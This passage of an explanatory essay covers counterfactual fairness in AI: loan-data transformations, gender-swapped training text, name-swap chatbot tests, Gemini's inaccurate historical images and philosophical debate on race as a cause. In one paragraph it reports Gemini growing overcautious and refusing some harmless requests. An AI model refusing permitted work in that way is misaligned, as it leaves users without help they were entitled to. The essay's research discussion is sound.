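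The table below gives the results of both comparisons. The parity score is 1 if the model's predictions favour neither group, and falls as the gap between groups grows. The area under the curve (AUC) measures accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as an approved application, above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers tested each model on the same kind of data it was trained on.

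| Data | Parity, simulation | AUC, simulation | Parity, Wisconsin | AUC, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| True FiND | 0.987 | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| Fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.994 | 0.713 |

In the transformed Wisconsin data, the approval rate for Black applicants was 67.7 per cent with fairadapt and 67.9 per cent with warping. Black applicants made up 5.2 per cent of the total, so the warped data contain roughly 840 more approvals of Black applicants than lenders actually gave.

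Equal approval rates also remove a conflict between measures of fairness. Developers may want a model to have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate, and equally reliable positive predictions in each group. A model provably cannot satisfy all three unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome. Since the transformation gives the groups the same rate, Leininger and colleagues could come close to satisfying all three.

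To check whether the transformed data resembled the FiND world, Leininger and colleagues trained 11 models on the original data, with increasingly strong penalties for unequal predictions. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy on the original test data but increased it on the transformed test data, as they had on the true FiND data in the simulations. The researchers conclude that the transformation succeeded.

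This is weak evidence that they found the right corrected world. The transformation equalises approval rates by design, and a model whose predictions are equal across groups will tend to do better on data with equal rates. If Black applicants had been the reference group, both groups would have been approved at a rate of about 48.6 per cent, and the data could have passed the same check. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker had warned that measures such as demographic parity can neither prove nor disprove that warping works.

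The mortgage results have another limitation. As Leininger and colleagues note, the data show whether a lender approved each application but not whether the borrower repaid. The model therefore predicts lenders' decisions. That might be enough if prejudice among lenders were the only injustice to correct. But if past injustice also left Black families with less wealth, a lender would want to know how many applicants would have repaid without that injustice. Approval records cannot show this, however well the transformation works.

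The Wisconsin model also used very few features. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) show in *Privilege Scores* how much this can matter. They define a person's *privilege score* as the prediction for them in the real world minus the prediction in the corrected one. They suggest that a rejected applicant could use this score to challenge a bank, and they calculate confidence intervals for it by resampling the data. In their experiments they assume the causal diagram is correct, so the intervals do not account for errors in it.

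Bothmann and colleagues had data on 14,758 mortgage applications in Louisiana, and used 80 per cent to build their models and the rest to test them. For test applicants who were not white, the predicted chance of approval was on average 25 percentage points lower in the real world than in the corrected one. Only about 7 of those points came from transforming the size of the loan, its purpose and the applicant's debt. They conclude that the main causes appear to be missing from the data, though direct discrimination by lenders could also explain the result.

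The strict FiND world removes the whole gap either way. But designers who want to keep acceptable paths need to know what the paths are, and they cannot tell from these data whether most of the gap comes from prejudice, credit history or something else. Richer data can help. In a similar analysis of law students, Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was 15 points lower in the real world than in the corrected one, and entrance exam scores accounted for 11 of those points. A law school could at least discuss whether that path was acceptable.

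### Why fairness and accuracy stop conflicting

Leininger and colleagues argue that designers no longer have to choose between fairness and accuracy once they move to the FiND world. This is true in the sense that accuracy there means agreement with the transformed outcomes. Lenders approved about 49 of every 100 Black applicants in Wisconsin. A model that approves 68 of them, the same rate as for White applicants, must disagree with at least 19 of the lenders' decisions. In the transformed data, 68 of the 100 are approved, so the same model could match all 100 outcomes without changing any of its predictions.

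The similar AUCs in the table show that one model can predict transformed approvals about as well as another can predict real ones. The two models are tested on different outcomes, so similar AUCs don't mean that either model is better. Because about 95 per cent of the Wisconsin applicants were White, changing the records of Black applicants could not have changed the overall AUC much.

Anthis and Veitch prove that fairness and accuracy can also coincide when nobody has changed the outcomes. Their theorem covers biased samples, where the protected attribute and the outcome are associated only because of how people came to be included in the data. It assumes that nothing else in the causal model affects the attribute, and that the attribute and the outcome do not affect each other. It also assumes that, once a person's attribute and the features it does not affect are known, the remaining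 features add no information about the outcome.

Now take the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased sample. The theorem says that it is also the most accurate of all predictors, fair or unfair, in the population without the selection, if either of two conditions holds:

- **Selection on predictors.** Inclusion depends on the protected attribute and on features that help to predict the outcome. For example, a bank may have records only for people who chose to use it, and their choice may have depended on their finances and their group.
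- **Selection on the outcome.** Inclusion depends on the protected attribute and on the outcome itself, and the outcome is equally common in the sample and in the population. For example, a hospital may have data only for people who had a laboratory test, when both illness and higher social status make people more likely to have one.

To prove this, let Z be the features that the attribute does not affect. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only Z, so its best prediction for a person is the average outcome among people with the same Z. In the population without selection, the other features add nothing, so the best possible prediction is also the average outcome for that Z. The two predictions match if this average is the same in the sample and in the population. Selection on predictors leaves the relation between Z and the outcome unchanged, so the averages are equal. Selection on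 the outcome changes only how common each outcome is, not how Z varies among people with the same outcome. By Bayes' theorem, the averages are then equal if each outcome is as common in the sample as in the population.

Anthis and Veitch illustrated the theorem with a dataset on adults' incomes, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and several kinds of bias. When selection into the dataset depended on the outcome, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (86.1 per cent against 87.7) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6 against 85.7). The theorem gives no such guarantee when the recorded outcomes are wrong, for example because police record some people's crimes more often than others'. In the experiment with wrong outcomes, the fair predictor was 82.0 per cent accurate on the unbiased data, compared with 86.7 per cent for a model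 trained on unbiased data.

Past injustice often changes people's circumstances as well as biasing samples. In the savings example, the law left group 1 with less money, and people with less money are more likely to default. Group membership therefore affects repayment, while the theorem assumes it does not. The theorem's unbiased population is also part of society as it is. A bank that met the theorem's conditions could learn who is likely to repay today and eventually check its predictions against what borrowers did, but it could not check a prediction about who would have repaid if the law had never existed.

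## Do language and image models aim at a corrected world?

Developers who transform loan records can replace the figures in the column that an injustice affected. Language and image models learn from text and pictures, which have no such column, but their developers face the same question. When people ask for a picture of "a surgeon" without specifying a man or a woman, the model will produce some mix of the two over many requests, and its developers have to decide what that mix should match.

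### Which world a request is about

Suppose women are 15 per cent of the surgeons in a model's training pictures and 30 per cent of practising surgeons, and would be 45 per cent if medical schools and hospitals had never discriminated. The prompt "a surgeon" doesn't specify which of these shares the model's images should match. A newspaper illustrating today's surgical workforce needs 30 per cent. A school designing a careers poster might prefer 45 per cent, or half, because it wants girls to see surgery as open to them.

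A request for "a senator in 1850" leaves less room for interpretation. Every United States senator that year was a white man, and a history textbook that showed otherwise would hide the exclusion of everyone else. A novelist might want senators from an America that never had slavery, but would have to ask for them explicitly.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, sort tests of language models in a similar way. Descriptive tests ask about the world as it is, and normative tests ask how it should be. Correlation tests don't specify which, for example when they have a model complete "The woman worked as". More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks reviewed in the paper were correlation tests.

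For open requests, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not specify the doctor's sex, so a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) presents a similar tool for images, which shows users the mix of ages, races and genders that a model generates for a prompt and lets them change it. The target is then whatever the user prefers, and the paper warns that some users could change the mix to exclude people.

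### Training on swapped text

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced *counterfactual data augmentation*, which changes the text a model learns from.

1. List pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
2. Copy each training text, and replace every listed word in the copy with its partner.
3. Give the copy the same correct answer as the original.
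4. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

If D is a set of texts x with correct answers y, and c is the swap, the new training set is D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}. Lu and colleagues do not swap words that refer to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" stays unchanged.

They tested the method on models that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. Such a model might link "doctor" to "he" more strongly than to "she" in otherwise identical sentences. In one model, training on swapped text reduced the average gap across occupations by 66 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. With ordinary training, the gap grew as the model got better at its task.

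The method copies each text and changes only the gendered words. Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about surgeons, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". The copies add 20 with "he" and 80 with "she", making 100 of each. If the collection also has 100 sentences about midwives, 5 with "he" and 95 with "she", those also become 100 of each. Every occupation ends up half male and half female, whatever caused the original gap. Simple swapping does this even when the difference is biological. In an example from *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a man has hot flushes because of menopause.

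Swapping also leaves injustice in the text. "The university rejected her because she was a woman" becomes "The university rejected him because he was a man". This attribute change gives the sentence a different victim, but the university still discriminates, and a model trained on both sentences could learn that universities used to exclude men as often as women. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) refines the method, but a better choice of words to swap would not produce text from a society without discrimination.

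### Tests that change only a name

A chatbot can also treat its users differently. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and names often suggest sex or race. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six OpenAI models by sending the same first message while varying the user's stored name. The design resembles audit studies, in which researchers send employers matching job applications under different names.

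Another language model then compared the answers across 66 common tasks. If the chatbot advised Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor, that counted as a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary at random, the researchers subtracted the cases that reversed the stereotype.

The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers to users with men's and women's names, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of answers overall. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2 per cent when users asked for a story. In the tasks and models the researchers checked, reinforcement learning late in training reduced these biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. Human raters mostly agreed with the automated judgements about gender (a correlation of 0.86), but much less with those about Hispanic names (0.34),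 so the results on race are less certain.

OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 prompts chosen because an earlier model had given especially biased answers to them. In these prompts, the user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairytale.

The test holds the user's message fixed, so, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect bias that arises because real users from different groups may write differently or ask about different things. It also can't show which world the answers depict. Eloundou and colleagues note that "the chatbot which never responds has zero name bias", and a chatbot that made the surgeon a man in every story it wrote, for Mary and John alike, would also show no difference between the two names.

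### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and that Gemini added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it had users all over the world, and someone who asked for football players probably did not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a request for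 "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

Raghavan's reason for showing a range of people was that users want to see one, and the false images do not fit a corrected world either. A Germany without racism would have had no Nazi army for Gemini to draw. If Black Americans had been free to help found the United States, they would probably have changed its Constitution, which protected slavery. Gemini changed only the race of some of the people it drew.

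In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the same problem in two other image models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They compiled 756 groups of participants in historical events, such as a particular battle or meeting, and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders were present. They then used a classifier to judge the race or gender of the faces in the generated images.

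DALL-E 3 often got history wrong even without any diversity instruction. In 64.9 per cent of cases, it was right about whether a racial group should appear. Accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent when the prompt asked for people "from diverse racial groups". When Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in the event and add the facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6 per cent, even with the request for diversity.

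Google began to restore images of people in August 2024, when it introduced a newer image model. Raghavan's account implies a policy of showing a range of people for general requests and following the historical record for historical ones. This would prevent the worst errors, but it doesn't specify how wide the range should be. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI has said it wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default" and tested GPT-5 for political bias on 500 prompts. But objectivity alone does not determine which surgeon to draw when several figures would each accurately describe a different world.

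### Recognising when groups differ

Gemini's errors came from treating requests alike when they called for different answers. Most fairness tests could not have detected these errors. Wang and colleagues found that 32 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed rewarded models for ignoring group differences, so they built eight tests of *difference awareness*, with 2,000 questions each. Half of the questions require distinguishing between two groups, and the other half require treating them the same.

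Four of the tests concern facts, such as which religious groups could seek asylum from a given country. The other four involve value judgments, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans to a particular occupation, or no extra effort for either.

Each model gets two scores. Its difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which it chooses the right group. Its contextual awareness is lower if it also distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. For example, a model that chooses the right group on 800 of the first 1,000 questions, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 400 others, scores 0.8 for difference awareness and 800/1,200, or 0.67, for contextual awareness. Random guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

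Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts telling a model to avoid bias usually reduced its difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might deny it when given such a prompt.

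In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the four value-based tests with newer models. They also tried prompting in two stages, first asking whether group membership matters in the situation and then asking for the answer. The table shows difference awareness, in per cent, on the test about recruitment.

| Model | Asked once | Same question repeated | Repeated, with an instruction to be unbiased | Two-stage prompt |
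|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 89.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 79.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 80.9 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell sharply after the instruction to be unbiased, but it fell almost as much when the question was simply repeated (previous column), perhaps because the repetition led the model to treat its first answer as wrong. The low scores therefore do not show that the instruction itself caused the drop.

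Zhang and colleagues argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The two-stage results give this some support, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified group membership as relevant in 96.7 per cent of the recruitment questions, when it was relevant in only half. Some of its improvement may therefore come from distinguishing between groups in almost every question. The models also had to answer in a single token, so these scores may not reflect the answers they would give after longer reasoning.

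*DART* (2026) reports a training method that raised a small model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent. It also notes that researchers still lack a large independent benchmark besides the one by Wang and colleagues.

A model could score high without aiming at a corrected world. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the correct answer supports a special effort to recruit Black college teachers, because they are underrepresented today, but not Black sewing machine operators, because the groups are roughly balanced in that job. A model can get both right from current employment figures, without knowing how many Black Americans would have held either job if there had been no discrimination.

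### Equal treatment, a chosen mix and a different history

In the surgeon example, 45 per cent of surgeons would be women if there had been no past discrimination. Training on gender-swapped text pushes the figure towards 50 per cent, as it does for every occupation. A name-swap test accepts any figure, provided that Mary and John get the same one. Diversity tuning produces whatever mix the developers choose. They could choose 45 per cent, but only if they already had an estimate of the effect of discrimination.

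To make that estimate, they would need a model of how women came to be excluded from surgery and what women would have done otherwise. They would also have to consider what else would be different. If more women had become surgeons, fewer might have become nurses or teachers, and hospitals might have organised training and working hours differently. A picture of a woman operating in today's hospital would show few of these changes.

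Developers may have good reasons not to aim for the world that would exist without past injustice. Showing a range of surgeons can make a product more useful and avoid suggesting that only men do the job, regardless of how history might have gone. But if developers defend a particular mix as the one that would exist without past injustice, they need evidence about that alternative history, which swapped words and diverse images don't provide.

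## Does "had this person been of another race" describe a definite change?

Counterfactual fairness, training on swapped text and tests that vary a user's name all begin by changing someone's group. In the loan example, this meant changing G from 1 to 0, which a bank can do in a spreadsheet. It is harder to say what would have to be different in the world. The applicant might have had different ancestors, looked different, grown up in a different neighbourhood, or only ticked a different box on a form.

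### Must people be able to change a cause?

An early objection came from the statistician Paul Holland, who in 1986 defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which he and Donald Rubin had coined. In their framework, a cause is a treatment, such as a drug, that each person in a study could have received or not received, and its effect is the difference between the two results. Nobody can assign a new race to a 40-year-old loan applicant, so Holland counted race as an attribute of the applicant rather than a cause. On this view, statements about the "effect" of race describe only associations.

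Many researchers think this demand is too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, though nobody can stop the plates. Doctors once had no way to change blood cholesterol, but it would be odd to say that cholesterol began to cause heart disease when the first drug appeared. *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, also rejects the idea that a cause must be something people can change in practice.

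Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, gives the fullest version of this reply. Some epidemiologists had argued that the effect of obesity on death is undefined, because losing weight through diet may affect mortality differently from losing it through exercise. Pearl answers that an intervention on obesity in a causal model is an imaginary, minimal change that sets a person's obesity to some level and leaves everything else intact, including how the body responds. Physicists likewise discuss how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride, although they can change the pressure only by changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas.

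This is a good answer to Holland, but it assumes we know what nature is supposed to change. For obesity, Pearl can suggest a 1 per cent increase in the fat content of a particular muscle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* notes that "being female" could stand for several variables, and that changing each could affect hiring and pay differently. One change would be an operation that left an applicant's qualifications as they were, and another would be a different name on the application. A researcher could remove this ambiguity by saying which variable they mean.

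### Parts and effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a different objection, which would stand even if nature could change anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Causal models of race or sex assume *modularity*, which means that each mechanism in the model could change without changing the others.
2. Many supposed effects of race or sex are part of what the category is.
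3. Changing one of these parts therefore changes the category, and perhaps everything else that the category does.
4. So a calculation that varies the parts while holding the category fixed, or the reverse, changes the subject. It no longer describes race or sex as they exist in our society.

The first premise follows from how interventions work, since replacing one equation in a model makes sense only if the others would still hold.

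The second premise depends on the difference between a cause and a *constitutive relation*, in which one thing is part of what makes another what it is. When a rock breaks a window, the rock hits first and the window breaks afterwards. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded together are a water molecule, rather than something that produces one later. If a chemist removes a hydrogen nucleus from the molecule, what remains is a hydroxide ion, and we can't learn how water behaves from how the ion behaves.

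Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to religion, where most people already accept that membership is a social matter. Suppose researchers want to know how being Catholic affects an outcome such as getting a job. They draw a diagram with separate boxes for "Catholic", attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility, the doctrine that the pope cannot err in certain solemn teachings. They hold the belief fixed and vary "Catholic", or hold "Catholic" fixed and vary the belief.

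A researcher can easily describe one person who lacks the usual features of her group. For example, the researcher could tell an employer that Clara is a Catholic who rejects the pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. But the pope would still be a Catholic figure, so the employer's reaction to Clara would not show how employers would treat Catholics if Catholicism had no pope.

The problem is clearer when the intervention applies to everyone. Suppose all Catholics stopped going to Mass on Sunday and went to synagogue on Saturday. Modularity implies that "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and would have the same connection with infant baptism and the seven sacraments. That is hard to believe, since a religion whose members all did this would be a different religion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim only that if papal infallibility is part of what Catholicism is, then it is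 not modular.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

The same argument applies to graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Women tended to choose more competitive courses. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men.

A simplified version with two invented departments shows how this can happen. Suppose mathematics admits 60 per cent of its applicants and history 20 per cent, and both treat men and women alike. Out of 1,000 men, 600 apply to mathematics and 400 to history, so 360 + 80 = 440 get in. Out of 1,000 women, 375 apply to mathematics and 625 to history, so 225 + 125 = 350 get in. The resulting rates, 44 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women, are the actual overall rates.

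Pearl's model has two equations. Department choice depends on sex, D = f(S), and admission depends on sex and department, A = g(S, D). To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher could have everyone apply to mathematics and compare the admission rate if all reported being male with the rate if all reported being female. Or the researcher could let people apply where they actually would and change only the sex they report. In the simplified example, both methods give a direct effect of zero. The whole nine-point gap comes from differences in which departments men and women choose, and the model implies that if women chose departments as men do, 44 per cent of them would get in.

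Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that mathematics is "a male-y thing". More men apply to study it, and people, including those who decide on admissions, associate it with men. They think this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, sex would no longer have quite the same meaning and admissions committees might respond to it differently, so a researcher who replaces f cannot assume that g stays the same.

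How serious this problem is depends on how many people change. If one woman applies to mathematics instead of history, her chance of admission rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and mathematics remains a male field. If another 225 women in every 1,000 do the same, the 60 per cent may not hold. One reason is that the department has limited places, an ordinary causal effect that a better model could include. The change in what sex means is harder to include, because nobody has observed how committees treat women in a society where mathematics isn't a male field.

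Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that causes unfold over time, while constitutive relations hold at a given moment. The general pattern that women tend to avoid mathematics may be part of what being a woman meant in the 1970s. But one applicant chose her department years after she first met that pattern, so it could have causally influenced her choice. Their argument is therefore strongest against models that change the pattern for everyone, and weaker against models that trace how it affected one person.

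### What makes a decision discriminatory

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt that we could learn what we want to know from the direct effect of sex. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and unkind, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider significance. If schools and families also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would begin to resemble sex discrimination. The "direct effect" therefore gets its moral importance from the surrounding pattern, which causal models set aside as indirect effects.

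A defender of causal models can accept most of this. A mark on a ballot paper counts as a vote only because of electoral law, but we can still ask who would have won if one voter had marked a different box. Similarly, social context may explain why an officer's response to sex matters without being something a model has to vary.

The legal version of the dispute is about what to hold fixed. Pearl supports his account of discrimination with the ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2019). Under that ruling, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this test misunderstands both race and discrimination. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which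 Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up and a bank offers him a $50,000 loan without collateral or identification.

In an audit study of employers, a researcher might compare a Black candidate with a white one, giving both a high school diploma to make everything else the same. But segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may read the two diplomas differently. The researcher could say that both candidates went to the same mostly white school, but that would make the Black candidate unusual. An integrated school is another option, but few cities have many of them. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credentials. The researcher has to decide which differences an employer may fairly consider.

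Courts also have to choose what to hold fixed when they ask whether a person of another race would have been treated differently. In 2015, a federal judge ruled that the US government had not shown that a sheriff in North Carolina discriminated against Latino drivers. The judge objected that one expert's analysis of 20,059 traffic stop records did not compare similar drivers, since it left out factors such as the severity of their conduct and how they behaved towards the officer. But an officer who is suspicious of Latino drivers may also record their behaviour as more suspicious, so holding the recorded behaviour fixed could hide the discrimination. In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann similarly describe the legal test of whether something would have happened "but for" a person's sex as inherently ambiguous.

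Kohler-Hausmann instead treats discrimination as a *thick ethical concept*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept, such as chivalry, that both describes and evaluates. In her account, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Matched applications can still be good evidence of this, because most people think candidates with matching credentials deserve the same response.

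Kohler-Hausmann's argument explains well why a judge can't leave the question to a statistician. It helps the designer of an AI system much less, because it deliberately leaves open both what race consists of and which treatment is fair. A designer would have to settle both before a system could apply the definition. The argument is also about what discrimination is, so a bank could accept all of it and still ask how much the applicant would have saved under different circumstances.

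### Which alternative world is closest?

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an older account of counterfactuals that doesn't rely on causal models. They hold that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the supposed change occurs. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that "similar" is too vague for this account to help with race.

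Their example is Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 and would have got a mortgage if she had earned $60,000. Would she have got it if she had not been Latina? Suppose the lender looks only at income. In one possible world, Nora has a different ethnicity but the same job and pay, so the lender refuses her. In another, the usual relation between ethnicity and pay in her society still holds, so she might earn $60,000 and get the mortgage. The first world is more like ours in the facts about Nora, and the second is more like ours in how society works. The answer depends on which similarity counts for more.

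Counting resemblances between worlds is not enough to evaluate a counterfactual, even when race isn't involved. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, but a world in which he presses the button and it fails is far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis proposed rules for weighing similarities, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature and matching particular facts over as much of history as possible. He designed these rules with physical events in mind, and it is unclear how to apply them to Nora's ethnicity and pay.

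A causal model gives an answer, because it holds fixed whatever the change does not affect. But someone has to draw the model, and Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that two outcomes can be dependent in one model and independent in another. Pearl suggests that people can agree on how similar possible worlds are because they share a mental model of how the world works. That is plausible when the question is whether a rock broke a window, but people disagree widely about how ethnicity affects pay.

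The purpose of the question can often settle which world to use. A regulator looking for prejudice at Nora's bank has a reason to keep her income fixed, since the bank did not set her pay. Someone who wants to undo discrimination in pay has a reason to let her income change. The question can therefore be answered despite its vagueness, but the lender can't present the answer as a neutral finding about what fairness requires, because the choice of world depended partly on a view about fairness.

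### Thin and thick views of race

*Social constructionism* about race is the view that racial categories come from social practices rather than from biological divisions among people. Most of the argument so far depends on how much of society these categories include. On a *thin* version, society decides which features matter, but a person's race consists only in having those features, such as a certain ancestry and skin colour. On a *thick* version, it also consists in the position, treatment and meanings that go with them. (Kohler-Hausmann's "thick" describes concepts that evaluate, which is a separate use of the word.)

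The thin version leaves room for the causal approach. Segregated housing and poor schools would be effects of how people treat those with certain features, so a model could vary them separately. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that on a broad range of constructionist views, we can coherently suppose that one person's race was different, without relying on outdated biology. Some people would count as Black in one country and not in another. Kasirzadeh and Smart's suggestion that perhaps only a biological view of race fits counterfactual fairness therefore seems too hasty.

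The thick version makes it hard to say what "everything else the same" means. Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, asks what it could mean for two people of different races to be "otherwise equal" if race marks social difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) defend the thick version only briefly, arguing that a category must be socially thick for discrimination on its basis to be the special wrong that it is. This is a reason to think that some social facts belong to the category, but it does not show that any particular fact does, such as the choice of department or the size of a person's savings. They also offer no test for which features are parts of a category and which are effects.

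In the loan example, the applicant from group 1 has savings of 35, and changing G adds 20. Suppose living in a segregated neighbourhood accounts for 12 of the 20 and lower pay for the other 8. The basic calculation changes both and gives 55. A path-specific calculation that holds the neighbourhood fixed gives 35 + 8 = 43.

On the thin version, 43 is what the applicant would have had as a member of group 0 living in a group 1 neighbourhood. On a thick version that counts the neighbourhood as part of belonging to group 1, the applicant has only partly changed groups. The sum is still 43, but it is no longer the answer to "what if this person had been in group 0?" Phenomenal World (2020) argues more generally that any division between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous without an account of what race is.

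The figure of 55 is easier to defend. The calculation changes everything that differs between the groups, so it doesn't depend on which differences are part of race and which are effects of it. But the result then compares two positions in today's society, each with its own neighbourhoods and wages, rather than isolating the effect of a single trait. A bank might still find that comparison useful.

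Even this reading must hold fixed the 5 by which the applicant's savings exceed the average for group 1. Kohler-Hausmann writes that it makes no sense to speak of a white Eddie Murphy, because living as a Black man in the United States shaped everything about him from birth. The more of a person's life we count as part of their race, the less there is to carry over to the other group. If the applicant saved the extra 5 by working with relatives in a business that served group 1, it is unclear what would correspond to that 5 in group 0.

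Others besides constructionists recognise this difficulty. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, works within the interventionist theory that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise, but agrees that claims about race causing low income often violate modularity and rest on counterfactuals that nobody knows how to assess. Woodward still defends causal analysis, and would replace "race" with the specific mechanisms that put people at a disadvantage, which is one of several possible repairs.

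### When the injustice is part of the category

A history change seems to avoid these problems because it begins with an event. "Had the law never taken property from group 1" changes what a legislature did on a certain date and doesn't require anyone to change race, although the injustice may have helped create the group.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of gender, published in 2000, shows the difficulty. It defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates economically, legally or in some other respect because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Men are those whom society privileges because of the corresponding male features. Being a woman is therefore a social position, unlike being female, which is a matter of the body. Haslanger chose this definition to help people recognise and fight injustice, and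 accepts that if feminism fully succeeded, there would be females but no women.

An attribute change still makes sense on this account, since one person moves from a subordinate position to a privileged one while both positions continue to exist. A complete history change is harder to fit. In the earlier example, women would be 45 per cent of surgeons without past discrimination. If we also remove all subordination from history, Haslanger's definition implies that none of the surgeons would be women. Developers would have to say instead that 45 per cent would be female. But a female surgeon in that world would not have the social position that "woman" describes in ours, and a model trained on today's text has learned the word's present meaning.

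Race is harder, because there may be no equally clear substitute. Haslanger similarly treats race as a combination of ancestry, appearance and relations of power. Kohler-Hausmann describes how slavery, colonisation and segregation created the categories "black" and "white" in the United States. Without those events, people with the same ancestry might have lived there, but perhaps nobody would have grouped them together. A modeller estimating the average savings of Black Americans in that world would first have to decide whose savings to count.

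Bothmann and colleagues' FiND world faces a version of this problem, because people in it keep their actual race and sex but neither affects the outcome. On Haslanger's account, this is consistent only because the correction is limited. Society might still subordinate women in politics or at home even if a model removed the effect of sex on savings and repayment. If the model removed every disadvantage, nobody would be left in the group it was supposed to treat fairly.

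Critics of Haslanger's definition object that it would exclude a woman whom nobody subordinates, perhaps a powerful queen. On a thinner account, women and racial groups would survive the removal of any injustice. But the problem arises even without Haslanger's exact definition, provided that some injustice helps make the group what it is. It gets worse the more injustice designers want to undo. If a bank imagines away one property law, "group 1" can still refer to much the same kind of people, whom others continue to treat as a group. But the variable G may have no value for anyone if the bank imagines a past in which nobody ever treated them as a group.

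## Can the change be made definite?

Researchers measuring discrimination can often change something narrower than a person's race, so they don't have to ask what changing race would take. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. On this view, researchers have to know which effect they are looking for before they can judge whether they have changed the right thing.

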